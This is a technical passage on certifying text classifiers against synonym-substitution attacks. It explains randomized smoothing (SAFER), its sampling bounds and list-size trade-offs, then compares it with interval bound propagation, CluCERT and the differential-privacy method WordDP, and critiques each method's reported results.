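A better limit requires more information. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes collecting votes under several noise distributions when certifying, while predicting with only one of them. For "b a" with seven positive votes, it would help to know how the base classifier labels the three copies that begin with a. If only one of them is positive, six of the positive copies are shared, and the attack leaves at least six positive votes out of nine. But a real sentence has an enormous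 number of possible attacks, each with its own set of lost copies, so measuring them one at a time would bring back the problem the theorem was meant to avoid.

### Estimating the vote from 5,000 copies

The theorems use exact vote shares. For "b a", the defender can classify all nine copies and count the votes, but a text with only 12 words that have lists of 100 has 10²⁴ copies, so the defender has to estimate the shares from a random sample and allow for the error in the estimate.

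Ye and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its true value. Each draw here is 1 if the base classifier gives the copy a certain label and 0 otherwise. With n copies, the probability that the observed share of 1s exceeds the true share by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same bound applies to falling short by t or more. The bound doesn't depend on the true share or on the classifier.

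A false certificate could come from overestimating the winner's share or from underestimating another label's share. The union bound states that the probability that at least one of several errors happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With |Y| labels and a total risk of δ, Ye and colleagues give each label a risk of δ/|Y|. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/|Y| and solving for t gives

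t = √((ln(1/δ) + ln|Y|) / 2n)

The observed gap between the winner and the runner-up can be too large by at most 2t, except with probability δ. The defender therefore certifies a sentence if

observed gap − 2q_X − 2t > 0

All the experiments use n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01. With two labels, t is 0.023, so the test subtracts 0.046 from the observed gap. With the five labels of the second data set, a collection of Amazon product reviews, it subtracts 0.050.

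For the sentence "b a", the winner's true share must exceed 0.833, so its observed share must exceed about 0.856 (4,282 of 5,000 votes). For the review about the estranged characters, with R = 3 and the invented overlaps, the observed share must exceed 0.711. If 5,000 copies also split eight to two, the review would pass easily. With only ten copies, the margin t is 0.51, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify the review.

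The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many copies. With 1,000 copies, the test subtracts 0.103 from a two-label gap, and with 100,000 it subtracts 0.010. A stricter error rate has a much smaller effect, and lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% raises the subtraction from 0.046 to 0.055. Cohen and colleagues likewise found in their image experiments that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the error rate.

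Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit than necessary when the vote is lopsided. A share near 100% varies less from sample to sample than a share near 50%, but the inequality always allows for the larger variation. *CluCERT* and Cohen and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works from the exact probability of each possible vote count. If all 5,000 copies get the same label, Clopper–Pearson gives a lower limit of 0.01^(1/5,000), or 0.9991, for the true share at the same 1% risk, compared with 0.977 from Hoeffding. For "b a", it would lower the required observed share from about 0.856 to about 0.846. The change affects only the statistics, so a defender could adopt it without altering the theorem, the lists or the classifier.

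### One error rate per input

The 1% bound applies to each input separately. If a sentence doesn't meet the condition Δ_X > 0, the test will certify it at most 1% of the time. The only randomness is in the defender's draw of copies. A correct certificate covers every permitted substitution, so an attacker can't raise the risk by trying more of them.

The errors add up across a test set. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of 1,250 IMDB reviews with BERT, leaving about 158 without a certificate. If about 160 reviews fail the condition, the expected number of false certificates is below two. Even if all 1,250 failed it, the expected number would be at most 12.5, or one percentage point of certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues call a figure of this kind an "approximate" certified accuracy, and they found that correcting for the errors makes a negligible difference when the error rate is small.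 A certificate is false if the vote shares don't justify it, even if no attack exists.

When a test with two labels starts from the known true label, as it does in an experiment, the real risk is half what the formula allows. Overestimating one label's share is the same event as underestimating the other's, so the union bound counts one error twice. In ordinary use the true label is unknown, and the defender has to take the winner from the votes. The sample could then be wrong in either direction, so the full 1% applies. With more than two labels, choosing the winner and testing it on the same sample takes extra care. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by guessing the winning label from 100 draws and testing it on 100,000 fresh ones.

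Sampling error can also change the result when the defender classifies the attacked sentence, because the certificate covers only the vote over all possible copies. Suppose positive wins eight of the nine possible copies of "b a" and the worst-case attack reduces this to five. The smoothed classifier still returns positive. But a vote over ten random copies of the attacked sentence comes out negative about 25% of the time and tied another 23%. With 5,000 copies, the chance of a wrong majority is negligible. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the program abstains whenever the vote is too close, an attacker can make it abstain often by pushing the vote share just above one half, without ever changing the smoothed prediction.

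### Long texts

Ye and colleagues work with R = L, where the attacker may replace every word, so every overlap in the text goes into the product. A product of many numbers slightly below 1 shrinks quickly. With two labels and 5,000 copies, even a unanimous vote needs an overlap loss below 0.477, which means that the overlaps must multiply to more than 0.523. The table gives the largest number of words with a certain overlap that a text can contain if the defender is still to certify it, assuming that all its other words have an overlap of 1:

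| Overlap of each word | Unanimous vote | 95% of votes | 90% of votes | 80% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 64 | 55 | 47 | 32 |
| 0.98 | 32 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Larger samples barely change this. With an unlimited number of copies, a unanimous vote could tolerate 68 words instead of 64 at an overlap of 0.99, and 13 instead of 12 at an overlap of 0.95. The limit comes from the word lists, not the sample size. The table also gives the largest number of changes that the defender can certify in a longer text, where the attacker may change only some of these words.

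At the default list size of 100, the two-label test can't certify a text with 65 or more words whose overlap is below 1, however good the base classifier is. A word whose chain has 100 words or fewer has an overlap of 1. Every other word has a list of exactly 100 words, so if its overlap is below 1, it is at most 99/100.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews with K = 100 and R = L. At least that share of the reviews therefore contained at most 64 words with an overlap below 1, and considerably fewer such words where the overlaps were lower or the vote was not unanimous. Most of the remaining words must have had no synonyms under the 0.8 similarity threshold, or belonged to chains short enough to fit in the list, so the result depends heavily on how sparse the synonym list is.

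A denser list would make the same reviews much harder to certify. The list of Jia and colleagues allows at most eight substitutes per word, and their median review has 10³¹ candidates, so an attacker can change at least 33 of its words. If 33 words each had an overlap of 0.99, the overlap loss would be 0.28 and the winner would need about 81% of the votes. If each had an overlap of 0.98, the product of the overlaps would be 0.513, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

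## How list size trades accuracy against certification

The defender chooses the list size K. A larger K raises the overlaps, so the overlap loss shrinks and the winning label can be certified with a smaller majority. But a larger K also puts less closely related words into the copies, which tends to shrink the majority.

### Smaller majorities, weaker copies

If a word's overlap is below 1, it is at most (K − 1)/K. The table assumes this maximum for every such word, with two labels and 5,000 copies. The third column gives the largest number of such words a text can contain and still be certified by a unanimous vote. The last column gives the share of the sampled votes that the winner must exceed to certify a text with 20 such words.

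| K | Highest overlap below 1 | Most such words, unanimous vote | Vote share needed with 20 such words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 12 | Impossible |
| 50 | 0.98 | 32 | 85.5% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 64 | 70.5% |
| 250 | 0.996 | 161 | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 647 | 54.3% |

A larger K lowers accuracy because the replacements are further from the original words, not because more words are replaced. A word with a long chain stays unchanged in only one copy out of K, so it is already replaced 95% of the time at K = 20, compared with 99.9% at K = 1,000. But at K = 1,000, 98% of the draws are words that were too far from the original to make the list of 20.

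A larger K can weaken certificates before it causes any wrong labels. If it lowers the correct label's vote share on a review from 95% to 70%, the smoothed classifier still labels the review correctly, but the largest overlap loss that the certificate can tolerate falls from 0.427 to 0.177.

### Results for five list sizes

Ye and colleagues measured the combined effect on IMDB with a text CNN, a small network that slides filters over a few neighbouring words at a time. The attacker could change every word (R = L).

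| K | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

The gap is the share of reviews that the smoothed classifier labels correctly but cannot certify. It amounts to about a quarter of the correctly labeled reviews at K = 20 and under 4% of them at K = 1,000.

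Raising the list size K from 20 to 100 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.38 points and raises certified accuracy by 15.58. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and beyond K = 100 clean accuracy falls by more than the gap between them narrows, so certified accuracy falls too. Going from 100 to 250 narrows the gap by 2.08 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.26. Going from 250 to 1,000 narrows the gap by another 2.44 points but lowers clean accuracy by 17.29.

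A small gap therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier good. A program that labeled every review "positive" would have no gap, and its certified accuracy on a balanced test set would be 50%. At K = 1,000, the classifier has become considerably more like that program.

Some of the remaining gap at K = 1,000 may come from the test's allowance for sampling error rather than from the lists. Because of that allowance, the defender needs more than 52.3% of the sampled votes to certify a review even when the overlap loss is zero, so a review that wins with 51% can't be certified. Heavily diluted copies probably produce many votes that close. Sampling more copies would help certify those reviews, but increasing K would not.

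The result at K = 20 also confirms that the synonym list is sparse. The method certified 65.58% of the reviews, and each of those must have contained at most 12 words with an overlap below 1.

### The margin over interval bounds

Ye and colleagues compared their method, at K = 100, with the two IBP methods. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Method | Network | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
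| Jia and colleagues (IBP) | CNN | 79.74 | 14.00 |
| Huang and colleagues (IBP) | CNN | 78.74 | 12.36 |
| Ye and colleagues | CNN | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| Ye and colleagues | Char-CNN | 82.03 | – |
| Ye and colleagues | BERT | 87.35 | – |

Char-CNN is a network that reads text one character at a time. The test sets were random subsets of 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews, and their sizes affect how reliable the differences are.

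On IMDB, the CNN leads the better IBP method by 1.42 points, or about 18 reviews. If the two methods had been tested on separate random samples of 1,250 reviews, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so a lead of this size could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same reviews, the lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if their results differed on no more than about 82. Each method failed on around 250 reviews, for quite different reasons, so their results probably differed on more than 82.

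The reported IMDB figures don't quite fit a sample of 1,250. Every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.08, but only one of the 14 different IMDB percentages in the two tables is (88.48). Ye and colleagues may have averaged several runs or subsets, in which case the sampling error is smaller than this calculation suggests.

The lead also depends on K. At K = 250 it would shrink to 0.24 points, and at K = 50 both IBP methods would be ahead. Ye and colleagues report no separate validation results for K, so the 81.16% may be slightly inflated by picking the best of five scores on the test data. The 1.18-point difference between K = 100 and K = 250 is too small to distinguish them with this sample.

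The other two leads are much less likely to be due to chance. On Amazon the CNN leads by 10.92 points, which is about 710 reviews and 16 standard errors. BERT's lead on IMDB is 7.61 points, about five standard errors, and there the method benefits directly from being able to use any network.

Compared with random substitution, IBP seems to lose more accuracy in training and less in certification. In their own experiments, Jia and colleagues found that the CNN they trained for certification labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making the network deeper or wider didn't help. If the IBP network in the later comparison also had a clean accuracy of about 81%, nearly all its correct predictions were certified. Random substitution had a clean accuracy of 88.09%, about seven points above its certified accuracy.

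### Five star ratings

Certified accuracy on Amazon is less than a third of that on IMDB. Ye and colleagues report no clean accuracy for Amazon, so we can't tell from the table which reviews the classifier got wrong and which it got right but couldn't certify. Both are probably common.

The Amazon reviews have five labels instead of two, and neighbouring ratings are easy to confuse. Suppose the classifier gives five stars to 45% of a review's copies and four stars to 35%. After subtracting 0.05 for sampling error from the gap of 0.10, the certificate allows an overlap loss of only 0.025, which is enough for two words with an overlap of 0.99. A two-label review whose top label gets 80% of the votes can be certified with 32 such words.

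Synonym substitution is also riskier here. Jia and colleagues give changing "best" to "better" as an example of a substitution that keeps a film review positive. That may be fine if the task is only to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, but it can turn a five-star opinion into a four-star one. The attacker's edits can therefore change the correct answer, and the defender's randomly altered copies blur the same distinction.

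The Amazon scores look even worse next to a trivial baseline. A program that always returns the same label can't be fooled, so all its correct answers count as certified. With five labels, always choosing the most common one scores at least 20%, and more if the sample has unequal numbers of reviews per rating. Both IBP methods score below 20%, at 14.00% and 12.36%, and random substitution exceeds 20% by less than five points. Its advantage over IBP is statistically solid, but none of the three classifiers is much use.

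### Which synonyms the baselines faced

Ye and colleagues write that the IBP baseline ran "under the same setting", which suggests that all the methods were tested with the same synonym sets, though they don't say so explicitly. Their score for Jia and colleagues' method is consistent with this, since it is 5.5 points above the one in the original paper, which used a different word list.

The other baseline is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues tested their method on short film-review sentences and news stories, not on IMDB or Amazon, so Ye and colleagues must have run it on those datasets themselves. Huang and colleagues designed it for a budget of a few substitutions and trained with a budget of three. The method represents each sentence one substitution away from the original as a point, then multiplies each point's distance from the original by the budget. The region these points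 enclose contains every sentence within the budget. With a budget of 200, the points would move 200 times as far from the original, and the bounds would be extremely loose. Ye and colleagues probably adapted the method to R = L, but they don't describe how.

The independent rerun by Zhao and colleagues, against the word table of Jia and colleagues, produced less favourable results. It covered IMDB and a set of business reviews from Yelp.

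| Certified accuracy (%) | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | 68.60 | 83.81 |
| SAFER with BERT | 69.20 | 80.63 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own method | 76.45 | 90.58 |

BERT's lead over IBP on IMDB shrank from 7.61 points to 0.60, and on Yelp the small IBP network was ahead by 3.18 points, so the larger network no longer produced clearly better certificates. SAFER could still certify BERT, though, while Zhao and colleagues got no usable bounds when they tried IBP on it.

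Zhao and colleagues may have tuned SAFER less carefully than its inventors did, but the denser table also makes K harder to choose. K = 50 can certify a review only if at most 32 of its words have overlaps below 1. The median IMDB review has 33 or more replaceable words, so K = 50 could never certify it if they all had overlaps below 1. But a larger K may soon bring in words from the table's giant chain that reverse the meaning, so the best K for one synonym list may be a poor choice for another.

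### Replacement without a list

A defender could draw replacements from the whole vocabulary instead of from synonym lists. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* measured how this affects accuracy. Each token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same with probability 1 − β and otherwise becomes any other token in the vocabulary with equal probability. The table gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy in percent when the accompanying image is clean.

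| Corruption rate β | Tokens anywhere in the prompt | Tokens in an added suffix only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 75.71 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 32.38 | 94.85 |
| 0.5 | 3.81 | 88.84 |

In the last column, the random replacements affect only text appended to the prompt, so the original words stay intact. Accuracy falls slowly there, which suggests that most of the accuracy loss in the middle column comes from losing words that carry the meaning.

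These figures are not directly comparable with those for film reviews. The classifier, LLaVA-Guard, judges whether a picture and its caption are unsafe together. Accuracy starts at 100% because the researchers kept only examples from a collection of hateful memes that the classifier had flagged as a pair but not as a picture or caption alone. The percentages are consistent with 210 examples in the middle column and 233 in the last, so the large drops are not sampling noise. The same corruption rate would probably lower accuracy less on IMDB, because a long film review usually states its opinion several times, while a meme's meaning can depend on one or two words.

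The overlap calculation applies to any task. If an attacker changes one token, the replacement distributions for the old and new tokens overlap by almost exactly β. A majority vote can be certified only if the overlap loss is below one half, so certifying even one changed token would require β above 0.5. On the memes, accuracy had already fallen to 3.81% at β = 0.5.

The researchers' filter avoids this problem by not using a majority vote. It flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its copies look unsafe, which makes an unsafe verdict very hard to overturn. Even so, at β = 0.25 their text-only certificates covered an average of about one changed token anywhere in the prompt. Those certificates hold for any token the attacker uses, while SAFER's cover only the words in S_x. In exchange, SAFER's lists can overlap by up to 0.99 per word at K = 100, with 88.09% clean accuracy on IMDB.

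## Fine-tuning the base classifier on substituted text

Ye and colleagues trained their text CNN on reviews whose words they had replaced at random, rather than on the original reviews. The CNN later labeled the same kind of text in the vote, and it reached a clean accuracy of 88.09% at K = 100.

A network trained on ordinary reviews may label a review correctly and still do little better than chance on its randomly substituted copies, because they differ so much from its training data. At K = 100, a typical copy of a review with 30 words in long chains has nearly all of those words replaced. The defender draws each replacement separately, so the new words may not fit together, and many are not synonyms of the words they replace. For example, "The plot is totally contrived" could become "the conspiracy is quite artificial".

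Training can't make a certificate false, because the proof holds for any base classifier and the overlap loss depends only on the word lists. Training does change the vote shares, which affects how often the defender obtains a certificate. With the invented overlaps used earlier and a budget of three, the defender can certify the review about the estranged characters only if more than 71.1% of 5,000 sampled votes are negative. If a network trained on ordinary text gives it 65% negative votes, the smoothed classifier labels it correctly but the defender can't certify it. If training on altered copies raises the share to 80%, the defender can certify the review.

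The sampling test requires the defender to draw new copies after training. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the classifier doesn't depend on the sampled copies, so reusing training copies could make the vote look better than it is.

### SAFER's training procedure

Ye and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Draw a minibatch, a small random group of training sentences with their labels.
2. Replace every word in each sentence with a word drawn uniformly from its perturbation set.
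3. Calculate the network's error on the altered sentences, using the original labels, and take a gradient step, a small change to the weights that reduces the error.

Each time a sentence comes up in training, it gets new replacements. Training lasted 10 epochs (full passes through the data) on IMDB and 20 on Amazon, so the network was trained on about ten versions of each IMDB review. These are a tiny sample of the possible copies, and the network has to generalise from them to the copies used in the vote. Each epoch takes about as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training. The IBP models in the same experiments trained for 60 epochs on IMDB and 100 on Amazon.

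Ye and colleagues write that they tuned only BERT's top layer and used the rest of the network to compute features. If this means the final classification layer, training adjusted only about 1,500 numbers for a two-label task, because BERT represents a text with 768 features and the layer needs one weight per feature and label. The rest of BERT processes a substituted copy exactly as it did before this training. Tuning only the top layer seems to have been enough on IMDB. The smoothed BERT's clean accuracy must be at least its certified accuracy of 87.35%, less than four points below ordinary BERT's 91%.

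### From training loss to vote share

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is −ln p(Z), where p(Z) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label for a random copy Z. This loss is 0 when p(Z) = 1 and grows without limit as p(Z) approaches 0. SAFER's training reduces the average loss over random copies, ℓ = E[−ln p(Z)].

Jensen's inequality says that for a function that curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The function −ln curves upwards, so

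E[−ln p(Z)] ≥ −ln E[p(Z)], and therefore E[p(Z)] ≥ e^(−ℓ)

A low loss thus guarantees a high average probability for the correct label. For example, if the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct label on three copies, the average loss is 0.47. The inequality guarantees an average probability of at least 0.62, and the actual average is 0.70.

The vote counts labels, not probabilities, so the argument needs one more step. The network always chooses a label whose probability is above one half. On any copy that it labels wrongly, the correct label therefore has a probability of at most one half. If v is the correct label's vote share, the average probability is at most v + (1 − v)/2, which gives

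v ≥ 2E[p(Z)] − 1 ≥ 2e^(−ℓ) − 1

If the average loss on the substituted copies of a sentence is 0.1, the correct label gets at least 81% of the votes. A direct count raises this bound to 85.6%. Each wrongly labelled copy has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693, so an average loss of ℓ means at most a fraction ℓ/0.693 of the copies can be wrong. Ordinary training reduces the loss only on the original sentence, which is one of the possible copies, so it gives no such guarantee.

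The argument applies to the sentences in the training set and doesn't guarantee a low loss on copies of a new review. Cross-entropy is also an imperfect substitute for the vote. A copy on which the correct label has a probability of 0.001 adds as much loss as ten borderline copies, but it accounts for only one vote. Training can therefore focus on reducing the loss on a few copies that are unlikely to be corrected, when correcting several borderline ones would improve the certificate more.

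### How much the training helps

Ye and colleagues say that training on altered text improves the smoothed classifier, but they don't report results for the same method without that training. They tested ordinary BERT under attack, but didn't report its results when it labels the random copies. Their results therefore don't show how much of the certified accuracy comes from training on altered text.

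In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) used a gentler schedule for their method, WordDP, which relies on a different guarantee. They first trained a small recurrent network on clean text for several epochs, until it performed reasonably well, and then trained it on altered text, drawing one random neighbour of each training sentence. A neighbour is a different sentence that the attacker could make within the budget, so its new words come from the synonym sets instead of the wider perturbation sets.

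If the draw is uniform, it nearly always changes as many words as the budget allows, because most neighbours differ from the original by that many words. In the earlier example of 12 words with four synonyms each and a budget of three, 14,080 of the 15,184 neighbours change three words. When the budget is small compared with the length of the text, WordDP's network therefore trains on less altered text than SAFER's network does.

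Training with a little noise first can greatly improve accuracy, at least for noise other than synonym substitution. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to BERT's word vectors to defend against inserted words. With a noise level of 1.5 on IMDB, BERT's accuracy was only 50%, no better than chance. When they started from a BERT model already trained with a noise level of 0.1, accuracy rose to 84%.

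This head start is one of three training tools in *Text-CRS*. Another centres the Gaussian noise on the average word vector instead of zero. This has no direct equivalent when the defender replaces words. The third is a small network meant to restore the clean vectors before classification. It raised average accuracy by 10% for a recurrent network with GloVe vectors.

The restoring network and the head start could be adapted to synonym substitution. A defender could, for example, train with K = 20 before moving to K = 250. But the problem these tools address is probably milder there, because substitution always produces the vector of a real word, while Gaussian noise moves a word's vector to a point that corresponds to no word. Zhang and colleagues expect their tools to improve the substitution models too, but they trained those models without them and so have not measured the gain.

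They also tuned much more of BERT than Ye and colleagues describe, freezing only the layer that turns words into vectors. Their rerun of SAFER with 100 words per list certified 82.8% of 500 IMDB reviews, against 87.35% in the original run. The runs differ in samples, error rates and possibly word lists, so the lower figure doesn't show that tuning more layers hurts.

### Large language models without retraining

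A defender who can reach a large language model only through its provider's interface can't take gradient steps. The defender can still use the model as SAFER's base classifier without fine-tuning it, or try to make the randomly substituted copies look more like ordinary text. Image researchers call the second approach denoised smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes it as using a separate program to remove the noise from each random copy before the classifier labels it. The two programs together count as the base classifier, so the certificate remains valid as long as the cleaning program works only from the random copy.

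*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) applies this idea to text. It hides 30% of the words or word pieces in each copy, fills the gaps with a language model, and gives the result to a BERT classifier trained on ordinary text. Gietz and Kalita tuned the gap-filling model on text from the same source as the test data. That model has no access to the hidden words, so the condition for a valid certificate holds.

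*CluCERT* combines cleaning with synonym substitution for models such as ChatGPT-3.5. First, a language model ranks the input's words by importance, and the method discards the least important. It then makes 1,000 copies of the remaining text. In each copy, it keeps a random selection of words and replaces the others with similar words from WordNet (a dictionary database that groups synonyms), neighbouring word vectors and specialist word lists. BERT converts each copy into a vector that represents its meaning. The method drops copies whose meaning is too far from the original's, groups the rest into clusters, and keeps only the largest cluster. The language model labels the copies in that cluster, and the method outputs the most common label.

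The experiments used 2,000 examples from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), AG News (news stories in four categories) and GSM8K (math word problems). The table gives the average certified radius, which is the number of word changes the certificate is meant to allow. RanMASK hides words and leaves the gaps, while SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill them.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
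|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Filling the gaps and choosing the new words by lookup both help on all three collections. Clustering adds between 0.07 and 0.13 words. The lookup also makes the process about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, which needs the language model to generate the replacements.

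Separate tests on Vicuna, an open model, support the idea that a model without special training classifies natural-looking text more accurately than text with gaps. On SST-2, its accuracy on unattacked sentences was 84.2% when the gaps were left in and 90.4% when SelfDenoise filled them. On AG News, accuracy rose less, from 82.3% to 84.1%.

The radii are much less secure than SAFER's certificates, because the method looks up synonyms, and its overlap formula can fail in that case. If the attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", the program looks up synonyms of "polite", and the copies can differ from those made from the original text.

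The factor γ causes a second problem. In the proof, γ is the highest probability, over all sentences and attacks, that the label changes when a copy keeps a position the attacker has altered. The experiments instead set γ to the winning label's share of the votes. This assumes that the label is roughly independent of which words a copy keeps, but an attacker alters the words the label depends on most.

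Even if the independence assumption holds, the test can pass a sentence that an attack can flip when there are more than two labels. Suppose the winner has 50% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, and 35% of the copies keep an altered position. The gap of 0.40 exceeds 2 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.35, so the sentence passes. But if the attack makes all the affected copies vote for the runner-up, the winner falls to 32.5% and the runner-up rises to 41.5%.

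The results on mathematical problems show that something is wrong with the guarantee as stated. It covers any replacement word, including a different number. An average radius of 1.16 means that some problems have a radius of at least two, so changing "three" to "four" in them should leave the model's answer the same, even though the correct answer would usually change.

The theorem about clustering assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that discarding copies raises the winner's vote share and lowers every other label's. Even under that assumption, the radius doesn't always grow, because it is a whole number and a small gain in votes may not be enough to reach the next one. Clustering also breaks the independence that the test's interval assumes, because whether one copy survives depends on the other 999. If 600 copies vote one way and 400 the other, and the filter drops 300 of the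 minority, the winner's share rises from 60% to 86% although the base classifier hasn't changed. The attacked sentence may produce a different largest cluster, with a different majority.

The radius applies to the shortened text. An attacker who edits the full text may also change which words the language model rates as important, and the certificate doesn't cover that change.

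## WordDP: a guarantee from differential privacy

WordDP also classifies randomly altered copies of a sentence, but its guarantee limits the factor by which an attack can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome. SAFER's proof instead subtracts from the winning label's lead the copies that the original and attacked sentences don't share. Wang and colleagues at Emory University (not the team behind the Synonym Encoding Method) took WordDP's limit from differential privacy, by way of Lecuyer and colleagues' defence for image classifiers.

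### A sentence as a database

Differential privacy is a condition on random procedures that answer questions about a database. It stops the answers from revealing much about any one person's record. Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one record. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

P[A(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) in O]

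The privacy parameter ε is zero or more, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution for both databases, so it reveals nothing about which one was used. At ε = 1 no outcome can be more than 2.72 times as likely with one database as with the other.

For example, suppose a survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each person tells the truth with probability 3/4 and otherwise lies. Someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to reply "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so the survey has ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A single reply reveals little, but the average over many people still shows how common each answer is.

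WordDP treats the sentence as the database and each word as a record. Two sentences are neighbours if the attacker can turn one into the other within the budget R, so a single value of ε covers the whole attack, not just one word. If the classifier's random output is private in this sense, an attacker who changes up to R words can't change its distribution much. Privacy is only a mathematical device here, and Wang and colleagues stress that WordDP doesn't protect the training data. *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (Bollegala, Otake and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes WordDP from methods that do.

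Differential privacy suits this purpose because any calculation that uses only the output of a private procedure is also private, with the same ε. So if the random choice of a copy is private, the base classifier applied to it can be any network.

### The e^(2ε) condition

SAFER counts the labels that the base classifier gives to the copies, whereas WordDP averages the base classifier's probability for each label over the copies. This average is the label's score, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest score.

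Lecuyer and colleagues proved that differential privacy keeps such an average stable. If we plot the probability that a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds t, for each t from 0 to 1, the area under the curve equals the number's average. Under differential privacy, each of these probabilities can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the average can too.

Let p_A be the winner's score on the original sentence and p_B the runner-up's. After any permitted attack, the winner's score is at least e^(−ε)·p_A, and every other label's score is at most e^ε·p_B. The winner therefore stays ahead if

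p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B

With two labels the scores add up to 1, so p_A must exceed e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). The last column of the table gives the overlap loss at which SAFER would require the same majority.

| ε | Winner's lead as a ratio, e^(2ε) | Score needed with two labels | Overlap loss with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

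The ratio can be easier to reach with more than two labels. A winning score of 0.6 and a runner-up score of 0.2 pass the test for any ε below 0.55, even though 0.6 is well short of the two-label threshold at ε = 0.5.

Lecuyer and colleagues use a more general form of privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right side of the definition to cover outcomes that are possible with one input but impossible or nearly impossible with the other. Their condition for a certificate is p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B + (1 + e^ε)·δ. If ε is 0 and δ is the overlap loss q_X, this becomes p_A > p_B + 2q_X, which is SAFER's condition. SAFER is therefore also differentially private, using only δ. WordDP uses only ε, with δ set to 0, so every copy that the original sentence can produce must also be possible for every attacked version.

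### The exponential mechanism

Many private procedures add noise to a number, which works for pixels but not for words. In 2007 Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published an alternative, the exponential mechanism, which chooses one item from a list. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania illustrate the need for it with a pricing problem. Three buyers will pay up to $1.00 for an item and a fourth will pay up to $4.01. The best price, $4.01, earns $4.01, and a price of $1.00 earns $4.00. But $4.02 earns nothing and $1.01 earns only $1.01, so adding even a cent of noise to a good price can eliminate most or all of the earnings. The exponential mechanism instead picks a price at random from a list, with higher probability for more profitable prices.

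The mechanism needs a utility function u(D, r), which scores how good output r is for database D. The sensitivity Δu is the most that any output's utility can change between neighbouring databases. The mechanism selects r with probability

P(r) = e^(ε·u(D, r)/(2Δu)) / ρ(D)

where the normaliser ρ(D) is the sum of the numerators over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Changing D to a neighbour changes u by at most Δu, so the numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The normaliser is a sum of such terms and also changes by at most e^(ε/2). Together they change P(r) by at most e^ε. This proof requires the same list of outputs for both databases.

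In WordDP the outputs are sentences, and the list is the attacker's candidate set for the received sentence X, which includes X itself. The utility of a candidate Z is

u(X, Z) = e^(−‖f(Z) − f(X)‖₁)

Here f(Z) is the base classifier's list of label probabilities for Z, and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. If the classifier gives X probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and gives Z probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.6 and the utility is 0.55. A candidate with the same probabilities as X has a utility of 1. The mechanism therefore favours candidates whose label probabilities are close to those of X, whatever their words mean. Wang and colleagues take the distance to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a sensitivity of 1 − 1/e, about 0.632.

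The parameter ε sets how strongly the mechanism favours these copies. At ε = 0 all candidates are equally likely. A large ε concentrates the draws on candidates close to X, as measured by the classifier, which helps accuracy but makes the condition for a certificate stricter.

### From exhaustive sampling to n + 1 calls

Exact sampling is impractical because the normaliser depends on every candidate's utility, and computing each utility takes a run of the base classifier. The 12-word sentence in the earlier example, with a budget of three, would need 15,185 runs, and a typical film review would need far more.

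Wang and colleagues replace the exact draw with a weighted average:

1. Run the base classifier on the received sentence X.
2. Draw n candidates uniformly at random from the candidate set.
3. Run the base classifier on each candidate Z and give it the weight w(Z) = e^(ε·u(X, Z)/(2Δu)).
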